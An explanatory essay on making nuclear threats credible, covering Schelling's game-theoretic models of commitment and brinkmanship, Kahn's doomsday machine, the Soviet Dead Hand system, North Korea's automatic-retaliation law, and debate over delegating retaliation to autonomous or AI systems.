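# Automatic retaliation and deliberately created risk: two ways to make a military threat believable

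## Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening to harm it if it does. States practised it long before 1945, but nuclear weapons let them threaten almost unlimited damage. If the opponent has nuclear weapons too, carrying out the threat would probably bring the same damage on the state that made it, so the opponent may doubt that the threat is serious.

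Cold War strategists worked on two ways to make such a threat believable. One is to make retaliation automatic, so that nobody can decide against it at the last moment. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the other in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The threatening state starts something dangerous that neither side fully controls, so the opponent faces a real risk of disaster even if it does not believe that anyone would cause one on purpose.

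### Threats and belief

A red line is the act that a threat forbids, such as landing troops on an island. If the troops have already landed and the threat is meant to make them leave, it is a case of compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent do something or stop something it has begun. Compellence is usually thought to be harder than deterrence because the compelled state has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred state complies by staying where it is and can always claim that it never meant to move.

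Both depend on credibility, which is how likely the opponent thinks the threatened response is. A government's actual intentions don't determine its credibility, because an opponent may believe a bluff or disbelieve a threat the government fully intends to carry out.

Schelling described deterrence as exploiting force that a state holds in reserve, and said a good theory of it would explain how to skilfully avoid using that force. He contrasted threats with promises: someone who makes a promise has to deliver on it when it works, whereas someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails. An oversized threat can therefore seem harmless to the person making it. If I threaten to blow us both up when a much smaller penalty would have moved you, and you give way, my exaggeration leaves neither of us worse off.

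The two sides disagree about the island, but both would rather avoid a ruinous war, and the threat relies on that shared interest. It also carries an unstated promise not to attack if the opponent complies, since an opponent that expects the same destruction either way has no reason to comply.

### After the attack has happened

A second-strike force is a nuclear force that can survive an enemy's attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because they are hard to find. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can disarm the other by striking first. This protects fairly well against an all-out nuclear attack, because the attacker has to expect retaliation and the victim, with its cities already gone, has little left to lose by retaliating.

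A threat of nuclear retaliation is harder to believe when the attack it is meant to deter is limited. Suppose one nuclear state has promised to answer any seizure of its ally's territory with nuclear weapons, and a second nuclear state seizes a border province. The first state's leaders can now accept the loss, or they can launch a strike that may not recover the province and that exposes their own cities to the other side's surviving missiles. They had good reason to threaten retaliation while the threat might still prevent the attack, but once it has failed they have strong reason not to carry it out. The attacker could work this out before it moved.

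The threat is hard to believe because the attacker has a second-strike force, which could retaliate if the threat were carried out. If the threatening state could destroy all of the attacker's weapons in one blow, carrying out the threat would be monstrous but not suicidal.

By 1960, Schelling wrote, strategists had learned that a threat's credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. They had also noticed that preparing to fight limited wars can weaken a state's threat of massive retaliation, because it gives the state a less destructive option. They also recognized that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an opponent that has decided to defy it a reason to begin with an all-out strike.

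### The game without a commitment

Chapter 7 of Schelling's book contains a small game that isolates the problem. Its two players can be called the challenger and the threatener. The challenger moves first and either complies with the threatener's demand or crosses the red line. If it crosses, the threatener either does nothing or retaliates.

| What happens | Challenger receives | Threatener receives |
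|---|---:|---:|
| The challenger complies | 0 | 1 |
| The challenger crosses and the threatener lets it pass | 1 | 0 |
| The challenger crosses and the threatener retaliates | −X | −Y |

X and Y are positive numbers, so retaliation is the worst outcome for both players. For convenience, Schelling scaled each player's payoffs separately, with the best outcome at 1 and the second best at 0, and X and Y measure how bad retaliation is by comparison. If X is 100, retaliation would leave the challenger worse off than complying by a hundred times what it could gain by crossing unpunished. If Y is 100, the threatener would lose a hundred times as much by retaliating as it has just lost to the challenger. The scales can't be used to compare one player's gains with the other's, but the argument doesn't depend on such a comparison.

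Reasoning backwards from the last move gives the outcome. Once the challenger has crossed, the threatener receives 0 if it lets the matter pass and −Y if it retaliates, so it lets the matter pass. The challenger can follow the same reasoning, so it knows that it will receive 1 if it crosses and 0 if it complies, and it crosses. The threatener ends with 0 even though it had the power to inflict X.

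The size of X does not affect this result. If X rises from 100 to 10,000, the challenger still crosses, because it never expects to suffer X. The result depends on the sign in front of Y, because the threat is hard to believe only if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. If retaliating were pleasant or profitable, the threatener would do it, the challenger would foresee this, and the threat would need no further support.

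The game is played only once, but real states have repeated disputes, so a state might retaliate in one to make its threats believable in the next. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of an insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist can because it has a reputation to maintain for the next accident. This is a good objection to the game when the stakes are modest. But a reputation has value only to someone who expects to be around for the next dispute, and a general nuclear war leaves that in doubt, so the objection is weakest for the largest threats.

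A better objection is that the game assumes both sides are calm and fully informed. Leaders under attack may be furious or badly informed, so the challenger cannot be certain that they will act sensibly. Appearing irrational can even help the side making the threat. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and remarked that he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. When X is enormous, a small doubt about the other side's restraint might be enough to stop a challenger. But a government can hardly base its security on the hope that its enemies think it irrational, so the question becomes what it can do deliberately to make its threat believable.

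### Binding oneself

The threatening state can make a commitment, a step that removes its option of not carrying out the threat or makes that option worse for it. In his 1956 essay, Schelling called it a paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer simply says he won't go above $16,000, the seller will suspect, correctly, that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, and the house is worth only $20,000 to him. This makes his statement true, and once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

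Schelling himself pointed out that the seller can defeat the scheme by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment is worth less the more easily its maker, or anyone else, can undo it.

In the game of the red line, a perfect commitment removes the threatener's option of letting a crossing pass. The challenger then faces a choice between 0 for complying and −X for crossing, so it complies. The threatener receives 1 instead of 0 because it has fewer options. Schelling added the condition that the threatener must be quite sure nothing will go wrong. If the challenger crosses anyway, perhaps because it never understood the threat, the commitment guarantees the worst outcome for both.

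Governments have tried to bind themselves by milder means. They place a "trip wire" in an invader's path, often troops whose deaths they could not ignore, or they declare a promise to be a matter of national honour. Schelling's example of such a declaration was the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress authorised the president to defend Taiwan. These steps make backing down harder but not impossible. They also have to be visible, so troops stationed in a disputed area to prove that their government will fight for it also show the enemy exactly where they are.

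### Chicken and the steering wheel

The game of chicken is the best-known illustration of commitment. Two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Suppose a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve, and −1,000 for a crash. If the other driver is sure to go straight, it is better to swerve, since −1 is better than −1,000, but if the other is sure to swerve, it is better to go straight. So each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and the payoffs don't determine which of them should give way.

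Now suppose one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see it. She knows he can no longer swerve, so she will lose 1 if she swerves and 1,000 if she doesn't. She swerves, and he wins because he made himself unable to.

Chicken differs from the game of the red line in that both drivers are threatening each other, and either may throw away the steering wheel. If both do so at the same moment, they crash, although either would have won by doing it first. Schelling described a similar case in which two bargainers bind themselves by letter to incompatible prices, and the letters cross in the post. Throwing away the wheel also fails if the other driver doesn't see it happen, or if her own steering has jammed. In the second case she can't swerve even if she wants to, and the first driver can no longer steer around her.

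### Two answers

The first way to make a ruinous threat credible is to remove the choice of whether to carry it out. In automatic retaliation, a mechanism responds once its trigger is met, with no further human decision. The extreme case is the doomsday machine, a device that would answer an attack by destroying everyone. The advantage is that the challenger no longer has to guess what frightened leaders will want to do after the province has fallen. But it may still doubt, for example, whether the mechanism exists, whether it works, and whether somebody has kept a way to turn it off.

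The second answer is for leaders to keep the choice of whether to retaliate but create a risk of war that no one fully controls. A government that would never choose a nuclear war might well put its forces on alert or send warships into disputed waters, and each such step carries some chance that an accident or a misjudgement will start one. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. Brinkmanship is the practice of raising this shared risk to make the other side give way. The challenger has good reason to back down even if it is quite sure that its opponent does not want war.

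### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Weapons that choose their own targets take at least one decision away from people, which raises the question of whether they serve as automatic retaliation, deliberately created risk, or neither. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the newer text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

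The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, if the weapons can attack without further input. It excludes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A person still decides to activate an autonomous weapon, but no human decision is needed between activation and attack.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, observes that the American categories of autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the American categories, a machine's sophistication doesn't matter, so an old and fairly simple device can count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example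 of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. A much newer drone, the Altius made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, which makes it semi-autonomous when used that way. An opponent looking at the aircraft would have trouble telling whether its owner required that approval.

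The American definition may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Just Security reports that the Pentagon has 90 days to do so. As of July 2026, the 2023 wording was still in force.

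## Automatic retaliation: removing the choice

In the game of the red line, the threatener gives way at the last move because retaliating would only add to its losses. If a machine makes that move, the threatener's preference at that point no longer matters. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the title character tells the American president that a Soviet doomsday machine is terrifying because of an "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling". The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz quote the speech in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) to support a serious argument of the same kind.

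The argument for automatic retaliation is that an opponent doubts a ruinous threat because a person could decline to carry it out. If the opponent knows that a machine will carry it out automatically and that nobody can stop the machine, then, according to this argument, the opponent will not cross the red line.

### Would a person decline?

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought that a president might well decide not to retaliate. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reprints a passage in which he argued that a president whose anger cooled for long enough would see that nothing could undo the damage. The president might then think it made more sense to make the best of a bad situation than to take revenge.

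A machine would add little against an all-out nuclear attack, because ordinary nuclear forces already seem to deter one, as Schwartz and Horowitz accept. It would matter more against limited attacks. In a 1960 article, Kahn imagined the Soviet Union gradually squeezing West Berlin. He predicted that American negotiators would hint at something very violent but be afraid to go into detail, because "nothing that they could spell out would be credible".

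Retaliation might also not happen because the leaders who would order it have been killed in an attack aimed at them, which strategists call a decapitation strike. A machine could help here too, but it would replace leaders who can't retaliate, whereas the argument above is about leaders who don't want to. The best-known real systems are mainly for cases where the leaders are dead, so they are weaker evidence for the argument than they first appear.

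### A machine with nothing to lose

A computer has no cities or family to protect. The political scientist Dan Reiter, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, called giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment perhaps the most extreme way for a government to tie its hands, because a computer has no reluctance to take a suicidal action. Schwartz and Horowitz add that this holds only if nobody has programmed the computer to take the costs into account.

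A computer would also retaliate after a false alarm, so its owner accepts the risk of an accidental disaster.

The premise also fits some triggers much better than others. Sensors can register a nuclear explosion, but a machine would have to interpret whether armed men without insignia in a border province amount to an invasion, and it may get this wrong. An opponent can also try to stay just short of whatever the machine would recognise. Modern machine learning, in which a system infers patterns from examples instead of following written rules, doesn't obviously solve these problems. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that such systems are especially opaque and that there is very little real data on nuclear war to train them on.

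A government could respond by automating only threats whose trigger a sensor can detect reliably. That would be sensible, but it would not cover many of the small and ambiguous attacks for which ordinary nuclear threats are least believable.

### What the opponent can know

A driver in a game of chicken who throws away his steering wheel does it where the other driver can see. It is harder for a government to show that it has removed human control from its missiles, because the change is to software and procedures, and the missiles look the same from outside.

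Schwartz and Horowitz suggest three ways to make the claim believable. The government could demonstrate or test the system, announce it publicly so that leaders would lose face by backing down, or tell the opponent in private. These would help, but none would prove that nobody has kept a way to switch the system off. A test can show only that the sensors detect an explosion and that the rockets fly. A public announcement damages a leader's reputation only if someone exposes the bluff, which nobody will do if the threat works.

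Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the opponent doesn't have to be sure. Their argument requires only that it see some chance that the government really has built the system and switched it on. The payoffs in the game of the red line show how small that chance can be. Let π, the response probability, stand for the chance that retaliation follows a crossing. The challenger can then expect

(1 − π) − πX

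from crossing, which is less than the 0 it gets by complying whenever π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%.

This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the original argument. The machine's claimed advantage was that it made retaliation certain. If a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to stop the challenger, certainty was never needed, and a leader whom the challenger thought 2% likely to retaliate in a rage would deter just as well.

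### Will the opponent stay behind the line?

An opponent that believes the machine will retaliate may still not comply, even though almost any government would prefer compliance to destruction. It might try to disable the machine, for instance by hacking it, and Schwartz and Horowitz list hacking among the main dangers of automating nuclear forces. It might also make an irrevocable commitment of its own, or misunderstand where the line is.

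Schwartz and Horowitz expect an automated threat to work more often than an ordinary one, other things being equal, and any threat to work less often when the target has more at stake.

### The choices that remain

The most serious difficulty is that automatic retaliation still depends on people. Somebody has to design the machine and switch it on, and somebody may be able to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz concede this, and add that leaders may be reluctant to accept the danger and the loss of personal control. So instead of doubting that the leaders would retaliate, an opponent can doubt that they would ever have handed over the decision.

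The game shows why the opponent might doubt it. Leaving the machine off gives the threatener 0. If it switches on a machine that nobody can stop, let c be the chance that the challenger crosses anyway, through defiance or confusion. The threatener can then expect

(1 − c) − cY,

which is positive only if c is less than 1/(1 + Y). If Y is 100, the threatener must be more than 99% sure that the challenger will comply. Allowing for false alarms makes the condition stricter still. A challenger that knows all this may reasonably suspect that the machine is off.

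Even so, the doubt is smaller. A leader who orders retaliation after an attack is choosing ruin, while one who switches on an automatic system in advance is accepting only a risk of it, and governments accept risks of things they would never choose. A leader who would certainly not launch after losing a province might well switch on the system beforehand, betting that the province will never be attacked.

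An override removes this advantage because it lets the threatener make the final choice after the attack. A threatener that can stop the machine once the province has fallen will do so, for the same reason that it would not have launched by hand. Yet it has a strong reason to keep an override, since without one it can't prevent a launch on a false alarm. A machine that fires within minutes partly solves this problem, because leaders have little time to intervene and nobody can recall a missile after launch, but they also have little time to discover that an alarm is false.

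### Herman Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn had already taken the idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air Force Magazine abridged as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he asked readers to suppose that the United States could spend about $10 billion on a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders might bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

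Wohlstetter lists six characteristics from the same book that Kahn thought a deterrent should have. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on most of them. Nothing could be more frightening, and nobody could talk it out of responding. Its rule is simple enough to persuade anyone who believes in it. It is also cheap compared with the American defence budgets of about $100 billion a year that Kahn's 1960 article envisaged after a humiliation in Berlin. Its safety from accidents is less clear, because Kahn called it nearly ideal only after setting aside "such things as coding errors", which he considered important.

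The machine can't be adequately controlled. Deterrence might still fail, and Kahn wrote that the machine then "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a button for the president wouldn't make the design acceptable, because he doubted that the United States or its allies would pay billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over everyone else.

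Kahn's requirements that a deterrent be inexorable and controllable conflict, at least in the extreme, because a guaranteed response is one its owner can't stop. Kahn chose control. He had been wary of discussing the machine in case some colonel drew up a requirement for one, but the officials he spoke to unanimously rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would sooner surrender or run a large risk of surprise attack than buy one. In a memoir excerpt carried by WTTW, the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg recalled that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or would.

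If nearly every official would refuse to buy such a machine, an opponent has good reason to think that nobody has bought one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one as a deterrent.

Kahn also considered using a machine against lesser provocations. His "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" would have a computer supplied with extensive information about world affairs. The United States would publish a kind of criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own code first. The opening paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine, so the two codes would almost certainly clash, and neither government could call off its machine.

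### Tripwires

A tripwire uses soldiers to do part of what Kahn's machine does with a computer. NATO keeps a British-led multinational force in Estonia. The force is far too small to defeat a full Russian invasion, but an invading army would probably have to kill British soldiers, and a British government would then find it very hard to stay out of the war.

A tripwire makes retaliation less certain than a doomsday machine would, because after the soldiers were killed, ministers in London would still have to decide what to do. But a tripwire is much easier for an opponent to verify. Russian officers can count the soldiers and watch their exercises without knowing anything about British software.

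Automatic retaliation suits a defender of the status quo. The defender can station soldiers along an existing border and wait, for decades if necessary. War starts only if the other side attacks, so the other side can avoid it by doing nothing.

Compellence is harder to automate. Suppose a government wants its neighbour to leave a province. A tripwire is no use, because the neighbour can stay in the province without touching it. The government would need something like a machine that fires unless the neighbour has left by Friday. A slow or confused withdrawal could then ruin both countries. Schwartz and Horowitz add that people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and that a concession may leave the target weaker in the next dispute.

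An aggressor can get around this by taking the territory before protecting it. In the scenario that Schwartz and Horowitz put to British politicians and voters, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin then announces that an AI system will automatically launch a nuclear weapon if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. NATO only has to hold back, as in ordinary deterrence, but that would mean accepting the loss of a member's territory.

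They compare the scenario to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. India fought, and sceptics of nuclear coercion treat the war as a failure of nuclear blackmail. Pakistan's threat wasn't automated, so we can't learn from the war whether an automated threat would have done better. But the war suggests that a quick seizure may not persuade the victim to accept a new border.

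### Dead Hand

Kahn also described a less extreme device, the Homicide Pact Machine. If it failed to deter a direct attack, each side would automatically destroy the other. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, which came into service in 1985. Soviet leaders wanted it because they feared that an American first strike could kill them and destroy most of their missiles before anyone gave an order, and that President Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defences would then stop the few that remained.

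Many writers, including Schwartz and Horowitz, also call the system Perimeter. An essay in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Boulanin, keeps that name for one component, a set of rockets that could broadcast launch orders by radio if other communications had failed. Accounts of the whole system differ, and another essay in the same volume interprets it differently. In its semi-automated mode it seems to have worked roughly like this:

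1. Soviet leaders activated the system with a preliminary command, which prepared the nuclear forces to accept a launch order.
2. A network of sensors looked for the radiation, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion would cause on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors indicated an explosion, the system checked whether its communication links to the leadership still worked.
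4. If the links were down, the system passed the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
5. The officers could then launch the Perimeter rockets, which would transmit orders to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

Dead Hand determined who had the authority to retaliate, but people still decided whether to do it, so it was not automatic retaliation in the strict sense. It was closer to a way of delegating the decision to junior officers under conditions that leaders had set in advance.

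The officers' choice may have been only a formality. The journalist David Hoffman, whom the essay quotes, asked whether men who had drilled repeatedly with the same checklist, and who had permission from the top, wouldn't naturally do as they had been trained. Perhaps they would, but Soviet officers did not always pass on warnings from their machines. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at an early-warning centre, correctly decided that a warning of American missiles was false and didn't report it as an attack. An American planner could not have known whether the officer in the bunker would follow the checklist.

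The Soviet Union didn't tell the United States that Dead Hand existed, so American planners had no reason to think about the bunker. A system that the opponent has never heard of can't change the opponent's estimate of π. Dr. Strangelove makes the same point about secrecy in Kubrick's film, and the Soviet ambassador explains that his government was going to announce its machine the following Monday. Dead Hand may have made Soviet retaliation more likely, but it gave the United States no additional reason for caution.

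The system was still useful to Soviet leaders. Leaders who fear a decapitation strike are under pressure to launch as soon as they receive a warning, before they know whether it's true. With Dead Hand switched on, Soviet leaders could wait, because retaliation could follow even if they waited too long and died. They apparently believed that this made a crisis safer. The system could provide this benefit without any publicity, as long as Soviet leaders trusted it.

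The United States had similar communication rockets but never built them into a system like Dead Hand, because it feared that an accident could cause a nuclear catastrophe.

By 2025 Dead Hand was famous, and according to some accounts Russia still operated it. On 31 July Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and the deputy chairman of its Security Council, wrote on Telegram that Donald Trump should remember how dangerous the supposedly non-existent Dead Hand could be. The two men were trading insults online, and Trump had threatened new economic penalties if Russia didn't end its war in Ukraine. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements.

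This was a badly constructed threat. Medvedev named no red line, did not claim that anyone had activated the system, and offered nothing that Americans could check. The mechanism also didn't fit the dispute, because according to the usual account Dead Hand responds to nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and Trump had threatened economic penalties. Even someone who believed in the system would have had no reason to think it made such penalties more dangerous.

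### North Korea's law

The Soviet Union kept its mechanism for automatic retaliation secret, whereas North Korea has published a rule without showing that it has a mechanism to carry it out. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that, under a September 2022 law, only Kim Jong Un may decide to use nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers his command and control of them, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to an "operation plan decided in advance".

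North Korea's wording could describe either a computer that launches missiles or officers with sealed orders, though a plan decided in advance sounds more like the second. Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, suggested in a Reuters analysis, published by The Business Standard as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea*, that the wording may mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were dead.

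If so, a person still has to choose. With Kim dead, the official could launch and expect devastating American retaliation, or hold back and perhaps survive the war. Loyalty or fear of his colleagues might lead him to launch, but he faces much the same choice as the threatener in the game of the red line, and an enemy might hope that he would hold back.

The trigger is also much less precise than Kahn's five explosions, because a command system can be "in danger" before anyone has destroyed it. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* gives the law's separate list of conditions for using nuclear weapons, which includes some attacks that are only imminent. The vague trigger may discourage a wider range of attacks, including conventional strikes on communications bunkers, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to set off retaliation without knowing it.

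In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had gone further. According to NDTV's *North Korea Adopts Policy For Nuclear Strike*, which drew on The Telegraph, a constitutional revision in March had made a nuclear strike automatic if a foreign attack killed or incapacitated Kim. The report linked the change to the killing of Iran's leaders in American and Israeli operations a few months earlier. But the sentence NDTV quoted as the updated rule is almost identical to the 2022 version, and NDTV attributed it to the nuclear policy law rather than the constitution. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, told The Telegraph that the policy may have existed before.

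The constitution does seem to have changed the rules on who can give the order. According to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate the authority to use them. The date of the change is uncertain. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges that the text South Korea released in May probably combined amendments from several sessions of the North Korean parliament since 2021. North Korea put the full text online in November, and Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026) reported that it confirmed the earlier accounts of Kim's stronger authority.

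The revision provides for delegation, which adds a person to the chain, so it is evidence that "automatically" does not refer to a machine. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that North Korea may be trying to counter the threat of a decapitation strike by making retaliation credible even after its leader's death. Officers with standing orders might be enough to do that.

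North Korea gave up very little by publishing the rule, since Kim could countermand it tomorrow and no court would stop him. But anyone in Washington or Seoul who considers killing Kim now has to ask what his officers would do afterwards, an effect that Soviet secrecy could not achieve. If there is even a small chance that they would launch a nuclear strike on Seoul, that is a strong reason to leave him alone, whether or not North Korea has a machine that would retaliate automatically.

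## The threat that leaves something to chance

American planners can't know in advance what Kim's officers would do after his death, and the officers may not know either. Schelling wrote about this kind of doubt in chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he set out the second way to make a ruinous threat believable.

Schelling began with the rule of thumb that a government should normally threaten that it will retaliate, not that it may. Saying "may" admits that the government still has a choice, and the opponent can guess how it would choose. The exception is a government that says "may" because the outcome is partly outside its control. The opponent can't dismiss that threat by asking what the government would prefer.

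If the state defending the border province sends a few thousand troops to contest it, the attacker has to consider whether the two governments could avoid a nuclear war once their armies are fighting, even if both tried to.

### Where the chance comes from

Schelling named several sources of chance:

- Equipment can fail and cause an accident.
- Someone can raise a false alarm, or one side can misread the other. A government may also see, correctly, that its opponent has misread it, and fear what the opponent will do next.
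- Third parties can intervene, and people inside the armed forces can panic or make mischief.
- The machinery of decision is imperfect, so a government can't be sure what it will decide.

He wrote most about the last of these. In a crisis, a government's decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies its staff have finished and how forcefully advisers argue. An officer acting on delegated authority may decide differently from the president. So even an orderly government with calm leaders can't have a firm plan for every contingency.

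The danger of accidental war gives an opponent a reason to behave well only if the risk is contingent, meaning that it rises when the opponent crosses the red line and falls when the opponent complies. Schelling thought the Cold War already contained such a risk, whether or not anyone had planned it. When the Soviet Union put pressure on another country, American forces went on alert, and forces on alert are more likely to react to a false alarm. If Soviet leaders created a crisis and no war followed, they had little reason to feel safer next time, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safer.

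A government can't raise the risk just by announcing it, as in Schelling's example of one telling its enemy that it was about 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping the fighting under control, such as introducing new weapons, widening the area of combat or taking on a headstrong ally. The step should preferably be hard to reverse, because otherwise the opponent may wait for the government to lose its nerve.

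This gave Schelling a new reason for fighting limited wars. Strategists usually judged a small force by whether it could hold its ground. He argued that a small war between great powers also carries some chance of becoming an enormous one, so a government might deter an attack by being ready to fight a small war that it expected to lose. If the attacker came anyway, the defender would not immediately have to choose between starting a general war and abandoning its threat. If the chance of general war were one in twenty, both sides would probably escape it. He thought the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky, but he offered no evidence.

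Schelling also described the brink in brinkmanship as a curved, uneven slope that gets steeper towards the drop, rather than as the edge of a cliff. Two climbers roped together at a cliff edge can't frighten each other by threatening to jump. On the slope, though, a climber who moves down may slip despite his best efforts and drag his partner with him, so his partner has reason to worry about every step. A man who marches his captive into an unmarked minefield relies on the same fear, even if he doesn't want a mine to go off.

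### Two games of chess

Schelling returned to the subject in the chapter "The Manipulation of Risk" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using a modified game of chess. Besides a win, a loss or a draw, the game can end in disaster, which leaves both players worse off than if they had lost. In the first version, disaster follows at once if one player's queen and the other player's knight are both across the centre line.

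Suppose White gets a knight across first. Black could cause a disaster by moving her queen across, but she would rather lose the game, so she keeps the queen on her own side. If White's queen crosses first, Black keeps her knights on her own side. Two competent players will never reach disaster, because one of them would have to choose it knowingly.

The penalty changes the players' tactics, since each now gains by crossing early. An ordinary rule that forbade a queen to cross after an enemy knight, and a knight to cross after an enemy queen, would have the same effect. Neither player fears the forbidden move any more than a normal chess player fears moving a rook diagonally.

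In the second version, the referee rolls a die when a queen and an opposing knight are both across. If a one comes up, both players suffer the disaster. On any other number the game continues, but if the two pieces are still across after the next move, the referee rolls again.

White's knight has again crossed first. Black can now move her queen across deliberately, accepting a one-in-six chance of disaster, in the hope that White will withdraw his knight to avoid another roll. In the first version, White settled the matter by crossing first, because Black's move would have brought certain disaster. Here she can still contest it by taking a risk. White can also leave his knight where it is and see whether she retreats. The outcome depends on the players' willingness to face the next roll as well as their skill, and even two excellent players can end in disaster.

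The die could be replaced by anything whose result neither player can foresee or control. Suppose the referee writes a list of fatal turns before the game and seals it in an envelope. Nothing random happens during play, but the players are in the same position as before, because neither can predict which turn will be fatal. If White had secretly read the list, he could leave his knight in place on the safe turns without taking any risk. In chapter 8, Schelling was just as willing to speak of "processes that we do not entirely understand" as of "chance".

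### Rocking the boat

This method has its clearest advantage in compellence. If I block a road by parking across it, you decide whether we collide. To make me move, you have to arrange matters so that you will hit me unless I do. Schelling concluded that a compellent threat often has to be a punishment that begins at once and stops when the other side complies.

Nobody would deliberately cause a disaster that they were certain to suffer too, but they might create a moderate risk of one. If I say I'll tip our boat over and drown us both unless you row, you won't believe me. But if I start rocking the boat so that it might tip over, you may start rowing, even though you are sure I don't want to drown.

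In one of Schelling's examples, a European country with a few nuclear weapons wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. The Soviet Union would ignore a threat of outright attack, so each day the country sends a missile over Soviet territory, armed with a nuclear weapon that may explode at random. The direct damage matters, but Schelling thought the greater pressure came from the danger of a general war that neither government wanted. I doubt any government would try something so grotesque. Schelling also discussed a more realistic version, in which a column of tanks is sent up a blocked road to Berlin.

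An ordinary deterrent threat harms neither side if it succeeds, but this kind exposes both sides to risk even if it works. If I rock the boat too hard, we may capsize before you can reach the oars, which would defeat my purpose. Schelling suggested that a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance is somewhat like steady weekly damage equal to 1% of that disaster. The threatener has to keep the risk low enough to bear until the other side has had time to comply.

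The risk may also outlast the dispute. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling pointed out that two countries on high alert may both want to stand down but fear going first, because the side that relaxes early exposes itself to attack. Meanwhile, the alerts make misunderstandings more likely. An opponent has less reason to comply if complying doesn't reduce the danger, so Schelling wanted governments to plan in advance how they would stand down together.

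### How much risk a side will bear

How hard a side can rock the boat depends on what it stands to gain. Let a side's payoff be w if it wins the dispute, q if it yields and d if disaster occurs, with w greater than q and q greater than d. It can yield and take q. If it holds out, it faces a risk r of disaster, and otherwise its opponent gives way. Holding out is then worth

(1 − r)w + rd

on average. The side should hold out as long as this is more than q, so the highest risk that it will bear is

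r* = (w − q)/(w − d).

The top of the fraction is what a side gains by winning instead of yielding, and the bottom is the difference in value between victory and disaster. If q is 0 and d is −100, a side with w = 10 will accept a risk of up to 9.1% (10/110), and a side with w = 30 will accept up to 23.1% (30/130). In Schelling's second game of chess, one roll carries a risk of 16.7%, so only the side with more to gain would accept it. Two rolls carry a combined risk of 30.6%, which is too much for either side.

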